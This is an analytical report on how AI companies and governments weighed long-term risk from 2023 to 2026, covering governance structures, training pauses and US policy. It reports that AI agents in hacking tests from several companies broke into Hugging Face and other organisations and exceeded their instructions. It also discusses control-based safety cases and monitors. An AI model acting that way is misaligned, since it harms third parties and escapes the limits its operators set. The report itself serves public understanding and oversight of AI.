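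According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can argue that a model is safe by showing that it cannot do serious harm, that controls would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. For a training run, the first argument gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI would then have to show, for example, that the model cannot reach the internet and that monitors would notice if it tried. The July escape into Hugging Face shows how an argument based on controls can fail, and why OpenAI needs such an argument before it releases a model.

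The proposal would also fill a gap in OpenAI's existing rules. The risk assessments in its Frontier Governance Framework cover models it has released and some internal models that might escape human oversight. They would not necessarily cover a model still in training.

Unlike the proposal, which is still an aspiration, the "blocking" evaluation for GPT-6 Astra was a requirement. Such a test can stop a model without anyone having to persuade others, but it catches only the problems its designers thought of.

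A safety case also needs a sceptical reader. In the British nuclear industry, a government regulator reads the operator's case and can refuse permission. At OpenAI, the people who would judge the case work for the same company as those who want the training run to continue. Even a convincing case that a training run will not cause an accident this month would not show how the finished model might affect society by 2040.

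### OpenAI's foundation

How well rules like these work depends on who can enforce them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business, OpenAI Group, which is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The Foundation appoints the group's directors and can remove them.

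The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. These conditions are stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors decide how to balance profit against everything else. That duty is also hard to enforce. In a listed Delaware company, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over a breach of it, so being harmed by the company's product is not enough.

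OpenAI's structure has two weaknesses. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the group's board after the restructuring, so the nonprofit was largely supervising itself. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was the main exception and attended the group's board meetings only as an observer. The Foundation also held about 26% of the group. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, each percentage point is worth $12.5 billion, so halting an important model could reduce the Foundation's charitable funds, which a director could sincerely believe would also harm humanity.

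OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general may not be permanent. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes. Formal control can also fail if staff and investors refuse to accept it, as happened when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

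### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but it relies on a trust where OpenAI has a foundation. It published its prospectus, known as an S-1, in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares to the public. Five classes of share divide up the money and the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
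|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Limited matters only | No |
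| N | Mainly business partners | Generally none | Yes |

The seven founders each have one vote within Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct its 50.1% share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't agree, Founder LLC votes its share in proportion to everyone else's votes. This would matter most after a founder left, since the remaining six could split evenly.

The trust's directors form a majority on the board, while the founders can decide any ordinary shareholder vote. The board can dismiss Amodei, but the trust itself cannot. Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the company's charter normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors and a united group of founders could each block one. Outside investors could not block either. A buyer who wanted Anthropic to drop a costly safeguard would have to persuade one of the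 two groups.

Accounts of who can overrule the trust differ, partly because Anthropic kept changing the arrangement. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a shareholder check that required a supermajority, the size of which would increase as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. As late as June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

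The public prospectus gives insiders a larger role. In a close reading of it, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' votes on such special matters come from their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

This change protects the trust from investors who want higher profits, the danger that worried its early critics. It gives less protection against mistakes that the founders and their staff might share, such as believing that a model is safe because they built it, or that the world will be better off if Anthropic wins the race. An independent trust is most valuable in these cases, when capable and well-meaning insiders agree with each other. But trustees can also be wrong, and a company in which five outsiders had the final word would have no remedy if they were.

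The founders' power was added after the first of the prospectus's seven drafts, which had no founder share and left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's comparison of the drafts. The share has no expiry date, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that it will disappear once most of the founders have left, and that the board will then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. That would slow a hostile takeover. But thezvi expects the founders to keep control until well after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world, in which case the later arrangements would matter much less.

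The founders have a larger financial stake in the company than the trustees. Their special share carries no profits, but each also has an interest in more than 240 million ordinary shares. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. This reduces their financial incentive but does not remove it. Power is still less concentrated at Anthropic than at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, or at SpaceX, which owns xAI and is controlled by Elon Musk.

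The trustees' expertise is another concern. Anthropic wants trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who cannot judge a technical argument will depend on briefings from the company they are supposed to check.

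A prospectus is also useful evidence about priorities, because a company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. This warning proves little, because lawyers routinely include warnings that few people expect to matter. According to thezvi, Anthropic mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. The statement about building better AI is more revealing, because it commits Anthropic's business to the capability that its safety policy restricts most strictly.

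### The documents against the five-part test

| Part of the test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identify distant effects | Staff must cover a list of catastrophes and say whether the benefits justify the risk | Staff must cover a list of severe risks, with no procedure for benefits lost through delay |
| Estimate them | An overall level of risk, in no set unit | Severity and probability for most risks |
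| Have someone argue for those affected | Nobody has this specific duty | Nobody has this specific duty |
| Record the reasoning | Regular Risk Reports, partly public | A documented reason for accepting the remaining risk |
| Let the result change the decision | Two executives can refuse; delay is compulsory only in certain competitive positions | Leadership must withhold a model if the remaining risk is too high; the committee can halt a release |

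Anthropic has the strongest rules on recording risk assessments. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, and most others get a version with few deletions. Two hundred is less than 4% of a workforce of about 5,300, but enough to make it hard for executives to hide a bad assessment. Anthropic also goes further than other companies in requiring staff to weigh benefits. However, it doesn't tell them how to estimate what patients or customers would lose from a year's delay, so they could meet the requirement with a paragraph of general optimism.

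Both companies' rules are weakest in assigning someone to argue for the people affected. The Responsible Scaling Officer must help make the decision, so he or she cannot act purely as an advocate. The trustees and the members of OpenAI's committee are supposed to protect the public, but no rule requires any of them to present the case for people who will live with the technology in 2050, or for those who would suffer if it came too late. Either company could assign that task to a named person and attach the written case to its risk assessment, at the cost of a few salaries.

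## What AI companies decided, 2023 to 2026

The evidence about AI companies' decisions is uneven. Several people have testified under oath about OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, but the public knows about most of the 2026 decisions only through company announcements and press reports.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Within five days of the dismissal, the company agreed to take Altman back under a largely new board.

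Testimony suggests that the directors dismissed Altman more because they had lost trust in him than because they feared the technology, which many people had assumed was their reason. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Toner and McCauley also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

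But executives' candour with the board is partly a safety issue, because directors can't weigh a risk that executives haven't mentioned. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The sworn evidence comes from Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024 for "stealing a charity". The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and in May the court saw a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board's pre-release review. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026),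 which relies on The Verge's account. In 2025, the journalist Keach Hagey had described what appears to be the same episode. In her version, OpenAI's top lawyer told Murati he had never said the model could skip the board.

Murati now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, but she risked prosecution if she lied. If she is right, a single remark from the chief executive might have exempted a model from the safety board's review. That would be a serious weakness, even though an internal board that examines every model before release could satisfy most of the five-part test. OpenAI could easily fix it by requiring its lawyers to send any exemption to the safety board in writing.

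Altman told the court that he believed he was an honest person, then changed his answer to yes. When Musk's lawyer read him former colleagues' descriptions of his conduct, including Murati's, he repeatedly replied that he had not seen their testimony. He conceded only that he had heard people call him deceptive, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. OpenAI dismissed the case as sour grapes and said it was aimed at helping Musk's own AI company.

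The advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. OpenAI's victory therefore doesn't settle whether Murati or Altman told the truth about the safety board. The judge had also made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, so the trial revealed far more about how OpenAI's leaders treated each other than about how they weighed effects on other people.

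### What companies held back in 2026

Anthropic made the first major decision of 2026 to hold back a model. In April it offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He added that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though no outsider has checked that estimate.

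In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the break-in. OpenAI responded by pausing training for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

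The incident led other companies to find or admit similar problems. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Meta disclosed that one of its Muse models had hacked another company during a test. Google reported three break-ins by Gemini on 18 September, four months after they happened and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

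Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse launch over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The article does not establish what those concerns were, so it is unclear whether the hacking incident caused the delay.

OpenAI paused again later that month. It had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by visiting government websites without authorisation, and it promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", the Associated Press (2026) reports. A few days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models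 at persisting with difficult tasks, CBS News reports, so customers lost a useful improvement when OpenAI held it back. But persistence also leads a model to look for ways around restrictions.

| Decision | Trigger | When the feared harm would come | Who decided | How long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | Strong hacking ability | On release, or within months | Anthropic's leadership | February to June | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
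| OpenAI pauses training, August | Hugging Face incident | Immediately, if it happened again | OpenAI's leadership | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Competitive position, according to OpenAI; no figure |
| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests | Break-ins at three organisations | Immediately | Anthropic's leadership | Several weeks | Not published |
| Meta delays Muse | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Probably on release | Meta's leadership | Not published | Not published |
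| OpenAI pauses training, September | Agents exceeded their instructions | Immediately | OpenAI's leadership | About a week | Competitive position, according to OpenAI; no figure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | On release | OpenAI's leadership | Permanently; GPT-6.2 followed in nearly two months | Lost sales and a more persistent model; no figure |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No incident; a higher safety standard | Within months or a few years | Anthropic's leadership | At least six weeks, from November to January | Part of its lead; no figure |

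The column on who decided is inferred from the companies' rules, which normally leave such choices to senior executives. None of the companies published the names of the people who took part or the arguments they heard. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but this doesn't identify the people to question about those decisions afterwards.

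The losses from a pause are just as hard to establish. A company may lose sales, researchers and its lead, but it also has a reason to exaggerate these losses, and no company has published a dollar figure that an outsider could check.

### A delay without an incident

The last decision in the table is the most informative, because nothing had gone wrong. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to act in line with human values and intentions. Amodei said there had been no security incident or credible concern about one, and that he would extend the delay if he was dissatisfied with progress by January.

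While delaying its next model, Anthropic is moving over 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The reassignments suggest that Anthropic wanted more than good publicity, since it could have announced a delay without taking senior engineers off their usual work.

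Amodei announced a second restriction at the same time. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He presented this as a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic has also paused the general release of its new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the holdups in launching models "costly delays".

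Tech Trenches, a commentator's newsletter, is sceptical of Anthropic's announcement because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus in October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month, so the announcement presented known information in a more flattering way. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic kept launching products for customers all autumn, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

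Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A major index provider was adding the stock that same day, which forced index funds to buy it, so we can infer little from the rise about what investors thought of the delay.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. It looks smaller compared with how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models' abilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks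 of the year would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks did at the old pace. Progress won't stop completely, because Anthropic is postponing only one stage of training for one model.

### Whether a forecast was ever enough

Three of the seven decisions in the table followed an incident, and two followed evidence of what a particular model could do. Meta gave too little detail to classify its delay. Only Anthropic's pretraining delay was based on a general expectation of harm, and an incident had contributed to that expectation too. When Amodei first called for a slower pace, in September, he said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he worried a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within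 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

After an accident at a rival, a forecast of harm within about a year led one company to postpone a training run by six weeks. No decision announced since 2023 was based on a forecast of harm ten or twenty years away.

Forecasts of harm, with no accident to support them, had already failed once to make AI companies pause. In March 2023, Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman and Amodei did not sign, and no leading laboratory is known to have paused in response. Amodei now says that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.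 Critics of the letter, including the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, thought it neglected harms that AI was already causing.

Amodei has a point about 2023. A six-month pause in training would have revealed little about agents that didn't yet exist, and it would have delayed some useful products. The case also illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, because companies in 2026 have far more investment, revenue and competition to consider than they had when the letter appeared.

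Leaders may also have a good reason to prefer short horizons. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "the majority of our focus should be on the next few years". He believes this period will determine whether humans keep control of the future. If he is right, even someone who cares only about 2060 should spend most of her time on 2027. The argument applies less well to slow effects on work, education or politics, which could do great damage without any single year being especially dangerous. These effects appear in none of the seven decisions.

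The companies also did not publish an estimate of how much their delays would harm the people waiting for the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He also argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He named effects on both sides, which meets the first part of the test, but he did not compare their sizes.

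As a rough comparison with invented numbers, suppose AI-assisted medicine will eventually save a million lives a year, and a six-week delay postpones all of that benefit by six weeks. About 115,000 people would die who would otherwise have been saved. If the delay also lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people, it is worthwhile as long as the reduction is more than about 0.012 percentage points. Someone who thinks six weeks of security work achieves less than that should oppose the delay, while a larger reduction would raise the question of why Anthropic stopped at six weeks.

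There may also have been decisions that nobody announced, so the table can show only what moved companies to act in public.

### What the executives say about pace

By the end of 2026, the leaders of several AI companies were publicly calling for slower AI development. Anthropic said in June that the ability to slow AI development worldwide would "likely be a good thing", according to To Vima. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told CNN that he had a gas pedal but no brake, Quartz (2026) reports. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei published his essay six days later.

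Altman replied to Amodei the same day. He agreed that the industry needed "to pace the frontier" and made the same promise to give outside evaluators access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and the details needed work, but he did not commit Google to anything specific.

OpenAI's conduct matches some of Altman's words. The company paused training later that month and gave up a finished model. But the New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, says it has also worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI had called for binding national rules in September, and it can consistently prefer one national law to fifty state laws. Until Congress passes such a law, though, defeating a state's proposal leaves no rule in place.

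Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that this did not make greatly accelerating such research the right collective choice. A team in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues would reason the same way. He also discusses the best argument for training much smarter models quickly, that the world will need them to defend against other people's AI, but warns that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

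Anthropic is asking more of other companies than it has promised to do itself. Amodei wants Congress to stop developers from using their newest models to train later ones for 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days and does not apply to research on safety and security. The gap is defensible, since a rule that binds every company burdens each one less than a rule that binds only one. But Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work, and better AI tools often help with both safety work and other research.

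Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice in time if it can't. Thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country and company. Such a pause would remove his objection about authoritarian states such as China, so his answer would show how much weight he gives the other two reasons.

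Altman and Brockman raised the longest-term concern in an essay they published hours after Amodei's. They argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", since something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if it were perfectly aligned. This concern would remain even if every near-term safety problem were solved. OpenAI has not announced any decision based on this argument.

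### Pachocki's common limit

A promise to slow AI development is hard to check without an agreed measure of speed. Pachocki offered a measure in his essay "Perplexity and Intelligence", published in the autumn of 2026. He proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. He thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that these advances could outpace improvements in monitoring.

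Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that really came next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Its perplexity is 4, meaning its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

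The proposal has several advantages. Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before a model does anything dangerous, without guessing how it might be used. A limit agreed in advance would also be a clear example of the fifth part of the test, because a measurement would change the decision without another debate.

A limit based on perplexity has technical problems. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so they would need a common unit to compare results. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit by focusing on reinforcement learning. Unlike with most tests, a company that wanted to continue would benefit from a bad score. Pachocki anticipates some of these problems and proposes using perplexity together with other measurements.

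More importantly, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* points out. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and asked the industry to agree on common limits. OpenAI could have named a number for its own models that day, and other companies could then have argued that it was too high or too low.

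### The executives who disagree

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that warnings of human extinction are "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, accepts that some caution is sensible but thinks the warnings are turning into a panic and that companies should manage the risks themselves. Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's delay of Muse as an example of what a company can do alone.

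Zuckerberg's example partly supports him. Every delay in the table was voluntary, so companies can hold back without a treaty. But these delays lasted weeks or months and mostly came after something had gone wrong, and Amodei and Pachocki are worried about a period in which an accident might be too large to learn from. Huang's argument would be stronger if he estimated the chance of disaster, for example at one in a million, so that people could ask how he arrived at the number.

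Huang's company would also sell fewer chips in a slowdown. That doesn't make him wrong, and leaders on the other side have interests too. Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse him of hype and of seeking rules that would favour his company. These financial interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond what leaders on either side say.

### What employees say

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to pace AI development. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, so the concern extended to senior staff.

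The letter shows that many insiders already wanted a slower pace before any chief executive had published a plan for one. It can't show what share of employees agreed, because those who disagreed had nothing to sign. About a quarter of the signatories signed anonymously, even though OpenAI's chief scientist supported the letter. They may have feared consequences at work, or they may just dislike publicity.

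Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, saying that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic soon afterwards with his warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a system much smarter than people.

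Anthropic's official assessment is much less alarming. In August the company rated the risk of its models going badly wrong as "low", up from "very low". The two estimates need not conflict, because Anthropic was assessing its current models and Hubinger was looking ten years ahead. But the company's formal process only produces estimates for current models, so Hubinger, a senior employee, had to publish his longer-term estimate on social media.

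On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. The article, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some staff want to keep such models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that their leaders would choose profit over safety.

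OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back even at a cost. Both replies describe policy, and neither directly addresses the charge that executives underestimate the danger, which would be hard to rebut in a press statement.

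Readers can't judge how well the sources represent their colleagues. Two dozen people is a lot for a news story, but the two companies have thousands of employees, and worried staff are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Mills does not say how many of the sources made the complaint about executives, or how many work at the companies. Unnamed sources can also exaggerate without hurting their reputations. On the other hand, employees who speak openly may lose their jobs, so ignoring anonymous sources would exclude many of the people best placed to know.

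Events support part of the story. OpenAI had already shelved one model for exceeding its instructions, and within a week Amodei had given details of Anthropic's delay. The complaint about executives is less consistent with what Altman, Amodei and Pachocki have written, since they describe the danger in much the same terms as their staff. Employees and executives may disagree about how much to give up because of the danger, with employees considering a full stop and executives a pause of weeks.

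Either company could find out how widespread the concern is. Before each major release, an outside organisation could run an anonymous survey asking every researcher whether the model is safe enough, and the company could publish the result in the system card. That would show whether the people who spoke to Axios share their concern with 5% of their colleagues or with half.

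## What governments decided about AI, 2025 and 2026

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted the US government to slow AI development, but President Trump has declined. The European Union has postponed part of its AI law, Britain still does not have the frontier AI bill its government promised, and the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. Few of the reasons officials gave for these decisions concerned anything more than a few years away.

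### Trump's refusal of binding rules

Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In March 2026, Trump sent Congress his own AI proposals. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) includes protecting children, supporting creators and preparing workers for AI among its priorities, but does not include keeping AI under human control.

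Trump has given two main reasons for refusing binding rules. On 29 September 2026 he said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to The Journal's *After a packed-out White House lunch, Trump and tech bosses agree to*. He also described a race with China in which "you're going to have a winner and a loser", IANS reports in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

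Trump's comparison of AI to the industrial revolution implies effects that will last for generations, but he gave no estimate of them. The industrial revolution made countries much richer, but it also left governments to deal with dangerous factories and polluted cities for decades.

Trump had access to conflicting advice. At a White House lunch that day, he sat between Jensen Huang, who dismisses warnings of human extinction, and Elon Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Amodei also attended. But the guests named in press reports were executives and politicians, and none had the specific job of arguing for people who will live with AI in 2050.

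### A voluntary review before release

One near-term danger the U.S. administration takes seriously is AI's ability to find flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how good AI had become at this. The next month the Commerce Department announced agreements that let its AI testing centre, CAISI, evaluate companies' models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

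On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a broader process, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it qualifies.
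3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

Developers can ignore the process, and the order gives officials no power to refuse a release. The order also covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify because it could help someone make a biological weapon or might slowly put junior staff out of work.

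An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. A company can train its next model while officials examine the last one, so either review would delay it by much less than the full period. If a review did stop all of a company's progress, 90 days would use up a quarter to a half of the 6-to-12-month lead over China that Amodei describes, and 30 days would use up 8% to 16%.

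Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House finished the detailed framework in August but had no plans to publish it. It had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could train a model to do well or badly on them. But that doesn't justify hiding who takes part or what happens when a model looks dangerous. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever changed a release.

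### The White House Accord

After the lunch on 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
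- an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, 2026). A company could hire a lenient auditor, give it a narrow task and still keep its promise. A board committee alone offers little protection, since OpenAI already had one overseeing safety when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

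The accord is still more useful than a general statement about responsibility, because anyone can check whether a company has appointed an auditor. The signatories also accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the only dangers it mentions are hacking and biological and chemical threats. It doesn't cover slower effects or provide a method for comparing any danger with the benefits of an earlier release.

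### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

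Two weeks later Clayton sounded more like a regulator. In an interview described in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". He said companies are responsible if their products hack into websites, and that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. As an example, he cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during tests. Officials considered a new rule only after something had gone wrong, as with most of the companies' pauses.

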